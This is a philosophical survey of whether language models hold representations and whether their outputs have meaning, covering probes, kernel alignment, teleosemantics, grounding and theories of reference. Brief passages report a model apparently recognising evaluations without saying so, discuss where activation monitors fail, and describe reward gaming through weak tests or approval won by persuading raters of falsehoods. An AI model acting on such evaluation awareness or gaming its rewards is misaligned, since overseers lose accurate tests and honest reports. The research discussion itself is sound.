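In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a state that works like a belief. It should be accurate and logically coherent, the same method should decode it for every topic, and the model should use it. Coherence rules out the probes that failed on negations, but a consistent body of common opinion could also meet that requirement. Use is harder to check for beliefs than for grammar. We know what BERT should do with a plural subject, but what a chatbot should do with a belief depends on its purpose. A chatbot writing a story, for example, might appropriately output a statement it represents as false. Herrmann and Levinstein also note that the overall algorithm a chatbot follows is unknown.

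Even if changing the model's activations along the "truth" direction changes its answers, that direction is not necessarily the one the model normally uses. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that one team found 800 directions, all at right angles to each other, that could each make a model write code. Another team found 200 independent directions related to whether the model treats a request as harmless. The methods may be flawed, or the models may encode these things in many ways.

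The problem may get worse as models grow. Landau and Keren describe a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues (2026) showing that activations in larger models have more chances to correlate with a property by accident. So a direction that correlates with truth is, by itself, weaker evidence in a very large model than in a small one.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues were responding to a bolder claim, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as different models get larger and more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, because they are all approximating one underlying reality. The evidence comes from comparing the activations of different models, including models trained on images with models trained on text.

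We can't compare their vectors directly, because the third number in one model's vector doesn't correspond to the third number in another's. *Kernel alignment* instead compares which inputs each model represents as similar. For every pair of inputs, we calculate how similar a model's two activation vectors are. The table of these similarities is the model's *kernel*, and two models are aligned if their kernels match. Here is an imaginary example.

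| Pair of inputs | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog and wolf | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Dog and car | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wolf and car | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A simple score multiplies the two models' entries for each pair, adds the products, and divides the total by the square root of (the sum of the first model's squared entries × the sum of the second's). Identical columns score 1. A and B score about 0.99, although their vectors may look nothing alike, and A and C score 0.27. Huh and colleagues found that alignment tends to increase as models get bigger and do better on standard tests.

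Part of that increase comes from the measure itself. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. Two large models could therefore treat every input as similar only to itself, and a score that includes each input's similarity to itself would then be high even if the models had nothing in common. A standard correction is to shuffle one model's inputs, so that its "dog" might be matched with the other's "car", and see how high the score is by chance. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for size, many of the reported effects disappeared. Some local agreement remained, which suggests that models agree more about which inputs are close neighbours than about the overall arrangement. The group calls this an "Aristotelian" view.

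Landau and Keren argue that even genuine alignment would not show what models represent. Suppose two models confuse huskies with wolves. They will be well aligned, but their alignment doesn't show whether both misrepresent huskies as wolves or both correctly represent *husky or wolf*. Alignment doesn't solve the distance problem either, because two models trained on photographs might align because both represent animals, or because both represent patterns of light that animals tend to produce.

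I think this argument succeeds against the claim that alignment by itself shows that models are converging on reality. Alignment could still be useful evidence alongside tests of use. If two models had similar structures, and altering those structures produced the same errors in both, we would have reason to think that they solve the task in the same way. Landau and Keren similarly recommend identifying the vehicles and finding out how they contribute to success and failure in particular tasks.

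### Turning activations into text

Probes are also limited because researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. Newer tools are designed to read out whatever is there. One of them, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how small changes in a layer's activations would affect the model's output, and uses this to list words for the concepts present at that layer. Some of the measurements behind this estimate are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that mostly discards the noisy measurements and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the original did.

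Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, go further and produce whole descriptions. One copy of the model under study turns an activation vector into text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the vector from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe that it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and the team supported this finding with other methods. In another test, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with this tool than without it.

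Nothing in the training explicitly rewards the descriptions for being true, even though they read like reports of what the model is thinking. The first copy could in principle use certain phrases as a private code that helps the second copy reconstruct the vector but misleads a human reader. Accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the vector, but not what the vector represents. Researchers could test whether the model uses the described information by editing the description, reconstructing a vector from the edited text, putting it into the model and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

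Leading research teams have scaled back their aim of explaining networks completely. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could affect safety within 18 months. One reason is that models now reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, so people who read only its written output may miss more of that reasoning.

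Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The disjunction problem suggests one reason for caution about them. A monitor might respond to the model's belief that it is being tested, or only to text that looks like a test. The two will usually occur together, and a monitor that responds only to the text will be useful when they do. It will fail when a situation looks nothing like a test but the model believes it is one.

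## What training gives a network the function of representing

In a thought experiment Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns taps the underwater cable. Eventually it can predict how B replies to almost anything, so it cuts the cable and answers A's messages itself. As Williams retells it, the octopus can reply sensibly when A mentions coconuts, although it has no way of connecting the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller argue that a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

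Their conclusion concerns understanding, but Williams points out that the story raises a similar problem for internal representation. Interventions can show that a network uses a state that carries information about places. But if the network's inputs, outputs and training data are all text, the state may represent only patterns in how people write about places. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models learn patterns in human language about the world, not patterns in the world itself.

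In the original story, what the octopus gains doesn't depend on whether its replies are true. Suppose instead that A asks where to dig for water and, after finding some, celebrates by throwing fish into the sea, where the octopus eats them. The octopus's success now depends on where the water is, not just on what B would have said. On a teleosemantic theory, this could give some of its states the function of carrying information about water. To apply such a theory to language models, we need to know whether anything in their training makes their success depend on the facts in a similar way.

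### Is gradient descent selection?

Natural selection works on a population. Individuals vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the genes that helped them do so become more common. Gradient descent usually works on a single network, adjusting its weights directly to lower the loss rather than producing variants and selecting among them.

Learning in animals is a closer comparison. In Dretske's theory, conditioning changes a single bird's brain, connecting state C to turning away because C indicates toxic butterflies. Gradient descent can strengthen a connection for a similar reason. Suppose a unit in a network's last hidden layer is active when a sentence is about to name Poland's capital. Let *u* be its activation and *w* the weight of its connection to the output "Warsaw". With the standard loss function for predicting words, each example changes *w* by

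Δw = η (y − p) u

Here *y* is 1 if the next word is "Warsaw" and 0 if it isn't, *p* is the probability the network gave to "Warsaw", and η is a small number that sets the step size. If η is 0.1, *u* is 1 and *p* is 0.3, then *w* rises by 0.07 when the next word is "Warsaw" and falls by 0.03 when it isn't. If "Warsaw" comes next 80% of the time, *w* rises by 0.05 on average, and it tends to keep rising until *p* reaches about 0.8. The connection grows because the unit's activity correlates with "Warsaw" coming next.

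Training seems close enough to selection to satisfy teleosemantics. Shea counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* concludes that language models' training meets the theory's requirement. Some fine-tuning resembles animal training even more closely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

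Not every state of a trained network has a function. Weights start at random values, and gradient descent does not adjust a weight that makes no difference to the loss. A pattern left over from the random start may carry information that a probe can read, although training did nothing to preserve it. Other patterns are by-products of useful ones, just as the heart's thumping is a by-product of its pumping.

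The formula also shows why the octopus is still a problem. The earlier words in the text affect *u* and *p*, and the next word determines *y*, so the network is learning only from text. In AI alignment researcher Abram Demski's version of teleosemantics, a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why a map is about a territory and not the reverse. Demski's rule can, because a mapmaker changes the map to fit the territory. Pretraining changes a network to fit text, so on the simplest reading of Demski's rule, the network's states are about text.

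### The argument from fine-tuning

Stevan Harnad illustrated the symbol grounding problem with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every entry leads only to more unfamiliar characters. Language models process vectors instead of symbols, but one can similarly ask whether those vectors connect to anything except one another. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some language models nevertheless have states about the world.

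The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes two conditions from teleosemantics, one about information and one about selection.

1. A state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.
2. People's writing reflects the world they live in, so a network trained on their text can have states that carry information about that world.
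3. Fine-tuning rewards a model for accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is.
4. So fine-tuning selects some of the model's states because they carry information about the world.
5. So some of the model's states represent things in the world.

In support of the second premise, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. Williams objects that people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is true, but text can carry information about facts other than what is nearby. People write that coconuts grow on palm trees more often than they write that coconuts grow on vines, because coconuts do grow on palm trees. The correlation need not be strong, since *E. coli*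 navigates using a very weak one.

To support the third and fourth premises, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable, which strengthens the internal states that help to produce them. If the judges prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, fine-tuning will favour a state that links countries to their capitals because it helps the model to produce preferred answers. The model need not become fully reliable. If the state later leads to a false answer, it has failed to perform its function, as a diseased heart does.

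Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if fine-tuning made the difference between having content and lacking it, since pretraining produces most of a model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content doesn't depend on how impressive a system is, since simple animals have states with content and a complicated system might have none. This is a good reply, but a problem remains if pretraining has already built the state that links countries to capitals, because fine-tuning then only leaves it in place.

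A defender can say that a function may explain why something persists, even if it doesn't explain why it first appeared. Suppose fine-tuning would have weakened the state if it had led to false answers. Then the state's accuracy helps to explain why it is still there. This argument applies only to states that affected the ratings, which excludes a state about an obscure lake that no rater ever asked about. Such a state might still get content from a more general procedure that fine-tuning did favour, just as the rule that fixes the meaning of bee dances covers dances that no bee has performed before.

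The theory also implies that two identical networks can have different contents. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network that has only been pretrained but happens to have exactly the same weights as one that has also been fine-tuned. The two would answer every question identically, yet the first would lack any content that the second owes to fine-tuning. Some people will take this, like the case of Swampman, as a reason to reject historical theories of content.

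### Can learning to predict text be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can sometimes give states the function of tracking the world. There are far more ways to state facts than there are facts. Suppose there are 200 countries and 1,000 ways of stating what a country's capital is. A network could memorise all 200,000 sentences, or it could store 200 pairs of names and 1,000 sentence patterns, for a total of 1,200 items. The second method takes less storage and also works for combinations that never appeared in training. Training therefore pushes the network to keep track of the facts that the sentences describe.

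But the sentences might reflect what writers believe rather than the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in their 2026 blog post on the paper that their argument is most plausible in formally constrained domains, such as board games. The Othello network described earlier partly supports them, because it used an encoding of the board to predict moves. But in Othello, the rules and the list of moves completely determine the position, so the network would have learned the same thing from games that nobody had played on a physical board. The network is good evidence that prediction can produce states about more than which symbols tend to follow one another, but weaker evidence that it can produce states about physical objects.

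Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that prompts may provide another route to such functions. Given a few examples that match colour words to coordinates in a colour space, a model will often continue the pattern. On one theory, the network does this by carrying out a kind of optimisation as it processes the prompt, without changing its weights. If so, the prompt might give some of the network's states a temporary function concerned with colours. But to count this as selection, we would need evidence that the network compares possible states and keeps those that fit the examples. Success at the task isn't enough, since the network could be applying a procedure it learned in pretraining.

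### Warsaw and Kraków

Williams uses an example to show how much depends on what we count as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so for a while nearly everyone still writes that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". We can add a rater who has not heard the news either.

| Standard of success | "Warsaw" | "Kraków" |
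| --- | --- | --- |
| Which word people are most likely to write next | Succeeds | Fails |
| Which city is the capital | Fails | Succeeds |
| Which city the rater believes is the capital | Succeeds | Fails |

We can't tell from the model's behaviour which standard applies. Williams follows Shea and looks at what stabilised that behaviour. In pretraining, that was the probability of each word given the words before it. If the most probable continuation of a sentence was false, training didn't penalise the model for producing it. A model with only this history therefore has the task of predicting text, and "Warsaw" is a success. With fine-tuning on human ratings, false answers tend to get lower ratings *because* they are false, so Williams thinks a model with this further training can acquire the task of answering truly, which would make "Warsaw" a failure.

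A pretrained model could still represent the world as a means of predicting text. Williams imagines a model continuing a passage by someone who knows little geography. It might first retrieve the actual capital of Poland, then adjust its prediction to allow for the writer's ignorance. But another model might go straight from "Poland" to the words that usually accompany it, without any step that corresponds to the facts.

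Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities, using countries that people may mention more often with another city than with their capital, such as Australia (Sydney) and Nigeria (Lagos).

1. Find a layer where relations between activation vectors match both the pairing of countries with capitals and the statistics of which names occur together.
2. Adjust the activations so that they match the actual capitals more closely, and measure how the model's performance changes.
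3. Start again, and adjust them to match the word statistics more closely instead.
4. Compare the two results. If the model relies on a match with the world, the first adjustment should help it more. Weakening that match should also do more damage than weakening the other.

The measure of performance has to suit the model's training. It should be how probable the chosen words are for a pretrained model, and how often the answers are true for a model fine-tuned on human ratings. Williams notes that Chen and colleagues' experiment on geography didn't meet this standard, because they scored models without such fine-tuning on whether they named the correct country. They also didn't compare the effect of altering the match with geography to that of altering a match with word statistics.

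The proposed experiment could show that a network doesn't rely on a record of which names occur together. But the network might instead rely on a record of which city people *call* the capital. That record would nearly always agree with the facts, so pushing Australia towards Canberra would strengthen the match with both. Researchers would need to use errors that many people share to separate what people say from what is true.

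### Facts or people's beliefs?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at a major machine-learning conference, applies teleosemantics and reaches a different conclusion from Coelho Mollo and Millière. It argues that activation vectors in pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards representing the *beliefs* that people express in texts and in their ratings of outputs.

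This is a version of the distance problem. The fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland causes a rater to believe it, and the belief causes the rater to approve the answer "Warsaw". Developers often add a step by training a second network to predict ratings and using its scores as the reward. A state that helps the model get a high score might represent the fact, the belief, the rating or the score.

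On a teleosemantic theory, the vervet monkeys' call represents an eagle even if most calls are false alarms, because only the true ones explain why monkeys still respond to it. In fine-tuning, by contrast, a false answer that a rater mistakenly approves gets the same reward as a true one, and training strengthens whatever states produced it. The rewarded answers all have the rater's approval, but not all of them are true.

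One reply is that raters make different mistakes. If three raters each judge correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. A state that tracked the facts would then be much more useful to the model than one that tracked a single rater's peculiar beliefs. But majority voting does not remove errors that most raters share. A state that tracks what people generally believe would do at least as well as one that tracks the facts, and sometimes better.

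A stronger reply compares ratings with an animal's internal rewards. The young bird learned to avoid toxic butterflies because they made it vomit. The toxin affected its learning only through nausea, but we naturally say the bird's state represents a toxic butterfly rather than the coming nausea, because nausea evolved as a response to toxins. Similarly, developers ask for ratings because they expect raters to prefer accurate answers. On this view, when raters approve a falsehood, the reward has gone wrong and the answer isn't a success. The comparison seems fair when developers tell raters to check the facts. It is weaker when they ask only which answer the raters like better, because a false answer can then get a high rating without any failure in the process.

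Demski's question about what something has been optimised to fit suggests another way the process could go wrong. An answer can win approval by fitting the facts, or by persuading the rater of something false, in which case the rater's belief changes to fit the answer. Demski admits that lying is hard for this kind of theory to explain. A liar chooses words for their effect on the listener, and it would be odd if the words meant whatever the liar had optimised them to reflect. Demski therefore distinguishes the speaker's purpose in using a word from the meaning a linguistic community maintains for it. Likewise, an AI system rewarded for approval might produce statements with ordinary meanings for reasons that have little to do with whether they are true.

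### Is the connection to the world borrowed?

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, grants that gradient descent is a kind of selection, but asks "selection against what?" A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the world selects frogs whose signals track flies. Training selects a language model for producing suitable language. Raters may apply worldly standards such as factual accuracy, but Cojocariu argues that the connection to the world belongs to the raters, and that the model has it only through them. The frog, by contrast, has the states with content and also eats or starves depending on whether they are accurate.

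Cojocariu also distinguishes having causes in the world from being in contact with it. The moving fly controls the frog's signal, which stops when the fly is gone. Fires are distant causes of a model's weights, because they influenced what people wrote about fire, but the model's states respond only to text. Cojocariu imagines settlers who bring a model trained on Earth to Mars. Life there soon changes how they use words such as "heavy" and "outside", but the model keeps suggesting stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

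The Mars example shows that such a model doesn't keep up with the world on its own. But a settler's grandmother on Earth might give the same advice in a letter, and we would still take her to be thinking about air. She would be wrong in an ordinary way, because her information was out of date. Direct contact with a thing also seems unnecessary for thinking about it, since people can think about ancient cities that no longer exist. Cojocariu could answer that these people have many other thoughts that do depend on direct contact, whereas a text-only model has no such contact. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they think a chain of testimony can still be enough.

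Even if a language model's standards come from people, they can still concern the world. When Newsome's team trained monkeys to report which way dots were moving, the experimenters decided which responses would earn a drink, but it doesn't follow that the monkeys' brains represented the experimenters' beliefs. The important difference is that the monkeys' rewards depended on how the dots moved, while a language model's reward may depend on what a rater thinks.

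Cojocariu is therefore right that content which comes through raters is at least partly derived, since it depends on beliefs that already have content. But it need not depend on anyone *interpreting* the model's states. When someone learns about uranium from a teacher, their thoughts derive partly from the teacher's, but they are about uranium whether or not anyone interprets them. Independence from interpretation is enough for Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion, though it doesn't explain in general how content first arises.

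Cojocariu's own view is more radical. Like Hutto and Myin, Cojocariu holds that animals are connected to the world in a way that comes before any content, and adds that language gets its reference by coordinating with this experience. If so, teleosemantics doesn't explain even how the frog connects to its world. The objection is then mainly to teleosemantics, and it would apply whatever rewards people used to train a network.

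### Program tests and proof checkers

Developers also train models with rewards that don't require a person to judge each answer. For example, the model writes a program and gets a reward if the program passes a set of tests. In mathematics, it can write a proof in a formal language, and a proof checker determines whether every step follows the rules. Each kind of training leaves a different gap between what earns the reward and what people want from the model.

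| What training rewards | What directly determines the reward | How a bad output can still earn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting text | The next word | Many writers share a false belief |
| Answers that people prefer | A rater's judgement | The rater is mistaken |
| Programs that pass tests | What the program does on the tests | The tests miss a fault |
| Formal proofs | Whether each step follows the rules | The formal statement differs from the intended theorem |

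When the reward comes from running a program, it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the program. Suppose a model has a state that carries information about whether a loop will run one step too far. If the state helps the model avoid this mistake and so pass more tests, training will strengthen it. There is then a good case that the state represents what the program will do. Running a program is a physical process, so this content would not be just about text.

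A program can still pass the tests without being correct. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, and the only tests are the lists [3, 1, 2] and [5, 4]. A program that always returns the first number will pass both, so training will strengthen whatever produced it, although it would fail on [1, 2]. With such poor tests, we could say only that the model's states had the function of tracking which programs pass, not which are correct. Better tests, like more careful raters, would let fewer errors through.

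A proof checker's reward matches correctness almost perfectly, because a formal proof is valid exactly when every step follows the rules. But a state selected by this reward need only carry information about formal statements and what follows from them. It could represent that one equation implies another without representing anything physical that the equations describe. So automatic rewards can give a model standards that don't depend on people's beliefs, but they do so most easily in subjects such as programming and mathematics, and they don't help to explain how a model could represent physical objects such as coconuts.

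### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that connecting a network to a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient to ground meaning. CLIP, for example, is a model trained to match pictures with their captions. The pictures came from cameras, so they carry information about the world. But training rewarded only correct matching, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gave CLIP's states any function beyond that task.

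They say something similar about SayCan, a system in which a language model divides a request into simple steps and a robot carries them out. If someone has spilled a drink, the robot might find a sponge, pick it up and take it to the spill. But the robot's successes and failures didn't affect the language model's training, so the model's weights would have stayed the same even if the robot had dropped the sponge every time. On a theory that bases content on selection, connecting the model to a robot therefore didn't give its states any new content.

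The robot-control models in Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post are different. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series learned from combinations of images, instructions, records of movement and data on the position of the robot's own body. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training selected some of these models' states because they help the robot produce a certain result. Suppose a state tracks the position of a cup, and the robot grasps the cup only when the state is accurate. If training strengthens the state because of those successes, the state has the same kind of history as Shea's charging device. When the hand closes two centimetres to the left of the cup, we can say that the state misrepresented the cup's position.

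This depends on how the model is trained. A model that learns only by copying recorded movements gets a good score when its output matches the recording, whether or not the same movement would have picked up the cup. Such a model is closer to one that predicts text. The people who made the recordings usually did pick up the cup, so success still indirectly influences what the model learns. But if the robot learns from its own attempts, the cup's position can affect the reward without first influencing a person's actions.

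### Whole systems and unfamiliar contents

Many AI systems now combine a language model with tools such as a search engine or a memory that lasts between conversations. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system has the content. If Poland's capital moved to Kraków, a model that could search the news might answer "Kraków" although its weights still favoured "Warsaw". The whole system would then keep track of the capital better than the network inside it. Shea's theory suits this case because it assigns tasks to whole systems and contents to the parts that help perform them. The retrieved article, the activations it produces and the older association with Warsaw could all be vehicles, with different histories and sometimes conflicting contents.

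Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a network's contents don't match any human concept. Training favours whatever distinctions improve prediction or reward, whether or not people find them useful. Suppose a state is active for statements that are true, or that sound technical enough for most raters to accept without checking. Neither *true* nor *technical* would describe its content correctly, though a probe trained to detect either one might be quite accurate.

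To identify this content, researchers would have to vary truth and technical style separately, see which cases activate the state, and determine which of those cases explain why training kept it. The results could also change how we classify some errors. When an impressive falsehood activates the state, the state misrepresents it as true if raters were supposed to reward only true statements, but may have done what training selected it to do if training rewarded whatever raters accepted.

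## Whether a language model's words have meaning, and whether it understands them

Suppose a fault in the last step of a language model makes the program print a random word in place of each word the model selects. The activations inside the network are unchanged, so any that represented something still do, but the printed text is meaningless. It is also possible for an output to have meaning when the numbers used to calculate it have none. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank whose neural network gives a customer called Lucie a credit score of 550, which is too low for a mortgage. Lucie points to a number in the middle of the calculation, 13,483, and asks what it means. The bank says that it doesn't mean anything by itself. Even if the bank is right, the 550 is still an assessment of Lucie's creditworthiness.

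We can therefore ask about a model's words without first settling what its activations represent. Grindrod (2024) recommends this approach in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. Most philosophers have applied theories of mental content to language models, but theories of public language are the ones that explain what it takes to use a word meaningfully. Such a theory can't count every mark with the right shape as meaningful. An ant crawling across a beach might trace a sentence about Nero by chance, but it would not have said anything about him.

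### Words that come with a history

Grindrod's main argument uses Millikan's account of public language, which treats words rather like hearts or alarm calls.

1. People keep using a word in a certain way because hearers respond in a way that benefits both sides. Millikan calls this effect the word's *stabilizing function*.
2. Speakers copy words from earlier speakers, so each use belongs to a lineage.
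3. A word's meaning depends on the function of its lineage, and not on what is in the speaker's mind at the time. For example, statements have the function of producing true beliefs, even when nobody believes them.
4. A language model reproduces words because of how people have used them, so its words belong to the same lineages and have the same meanings.

The ant's marks belong to no lineage, because their resemblance to words is a coincidence. Grindrod also wants to exclude a simple program that prints whichever word most often follows the previous one. A word's function has to help explain why the word occurs on this occasion, and Grindrod thinks it does so only for a model that has learned the reasons behind people's choice of words. This seems doubtful, because people often write "heavy rain" because the phrase is useful, and that is why the program prints "rain" after "heavy". It may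 be better to say that the program's words have their usual meanings but rarely form a statement, as when someone draws word cards from a bag.

Names can get their reference from history in a similar way. On Saul Kripke's theory, someone gives a thing a name, and other people pass the name on. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models, using the example of a student who has never heard of the mathematician Peano. She reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, so she has referred to him even though her only belief about him is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can likewise refer to Peano without knowing much about him, because its training text contains "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". Hattiangadi and Schoubye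 (2025) retell the example in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* but reject the conclusion.

Grindrod uses a distinction from the philosopher Gareth Evans to explain how models still differ from us. *Producers* of a name can meet or recognise its bearer and so add to what the community knows, while *consumers* rely on that knowledge. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle", but a text-only model is a consumer of every name it uses. This concedes something to sceptics, since such a model could never have kept a name attached to its bearer without people's help.

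Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to libraries and photocopiers. A photocopy of a book has meaning although the photocopier has no intentions, and they think a model's new sentences also get their meaning from the text it learned from. But they raise a problem for this view. A model can draw a castle out of keyboard characters and call its left-hand tower "Bertram". Nobody has used the name for that tower before, so its reference can't come from the text the model learned from. Millière and Buckner describe two solutions. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model has beliefs and intentions, including the intention to name something, if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour. Jessica Pepp suggests a more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind, which may not require beliefs or intentions.

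Both solutions depend on what happens inside the model, but there may be a simpler one. If a computer assigns names to storms from a random list, the names refer to the storms because forecasters start using them. In the same way, "Bertram" could come to refer to the tower when a user replies "make Bertram taller". This doesn't explain what the name referred to before anyone replied, but the puzzle affects only names that a model invents.

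### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that history is not enough. Their argument has two premises.

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models don't have such intentions or beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners reasonably took her to mean the other.

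They then extend the argument to words that are not ambiguous. The same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something must connect a speaker to the conventions of one of them. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English. They think the speaker's intention determines which English is being spoken. These intentions need not be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her intention consists in one of these concepts explaining what she says.

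Kripke also required that speakers intend to use a name as others did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, so they are no longer referring to the emperor. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch replies that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use, which keeps new uses in line with old ones. Pepp goes further and argues that reference can pass from one user to another by mechanical repetition, citing children's use of words and cases in which people refer to something involuntarily. Grindrod adds Borg's point that even if people needed intentions to set up a convention, they don't necessarily need one every time they use it.

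The bat example supports a weaker conclusion than the first premise. It shows that an intention can select one of a word's established meanings, but without an intention the sentence might be ambiguous rather than meaningless. The developers' intention that a chatbot produce English could also help determine which language its words belong to, though not which kind of bat they are about.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye are more persuasive about words that depend on context. Their example is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could have been wearing the glasses, and either could have owned them. Grindrod accepts that such words need more work, because the usual alternatives to intentions include pointing, tone of voice and shared surroundings, which language models mostly lack. Some of a model's sentences may therefore have no definite meaning, even where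 the same sentences from a person would.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by pointing out that a model assigns "bat" the same number and vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the first step, because later layers change each word's vector to reflect the words around it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain how nearby words such as "mud" and "fish" can lead a model to treat "bank" as the side of a river. A model could therefore have separate states for the two kinds of bat. Researchers could swap these states while the model is writing a story and see whether the setting changes from a cave to a cricket pitch. If it did, the model would have something close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention.

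They would probably reply that neither state is a concept of a bat, because the model was trained only to predict which tokens follow which. Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for inferring from this training that a model does nothing but predict tokens. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever helps organisms to reproduce, but it has produced hearts, which pump blood. However, avoiding the fallacy doesn't show that the model has a concept of a bat. That depends on whether any of its states represent things outside the text, which was the subject of the previous section.

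Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose texts are exactly the same as ours. A model trained on their texts would end up with the same weights as a model trained on ours, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. But a historical theory already implies that two identical models can produce words with different meanings, because one model's words come from English and the other's from English\*.

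If their argument succeeds, we need to explain why chatbots seem to tell us things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that we give the outputs an *ersatz meaning* by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. When a chatbot outputs "A bat is a mammal that can fly", we take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and useful, although on their view there is no fact about what the word means here. This explains how people could learn from meaningless text. But the historical theories explain this learning more simply, because on those theories readers are applying the conventions that shaped the text.

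### Meaning as a word's role

Some philosophers think that a word gets its meaning from its connections to other words and thoughts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models can learn meanings of this kind. Many meaningful terms, such as "perpetual motion machine", don't refer to anything that exists. The meaning of this term depends on its connections to other ideas, such as that the machine would run forever without fuel and that physicists consider it impossible. A model can learn these connections from text.

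The theory works best for logical words. On this theory, to mean *and* by "and" is, roughly, to move from "A" and "B" to "A and B", and from "A and B" to either part. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic AND gate follows the same pattern, since its output is on only when both inputs are on, but the gate may just be controlling a lamp. The pattern amounts to *and* only if A and B can already be true or false.

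Millière and Buckner mention two further problems. First, if a word's meaning depends on all its connections, learning one new fact about dogs might change the meaning of every word. Second, the philosopher Ned Block's version of the theory included connections to perception and action, which text-only models lack. English\* is also a bigger problem for this theory than for historical ones. Its words have the same connections to one another as ours do, so those connections can't determine what any of the words refers to. But the connections may still be an important part of understanding a word.

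### Where the disagreements lie

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the debate into five positions and adds a sixth. The positions differ over whether models have *inferential* semantics (how pieces of text relate to each other) and *referential* semantics (how words relate to the world).

| Position | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? | Examples of defenders |
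| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | No | Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure matches the world's | Søgaard's earlier work |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, because of the history of its words | Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch |
| 5 | Yes | Only after training on human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| 6 | Yes | Yes, because of both structure and history | Søgaard |

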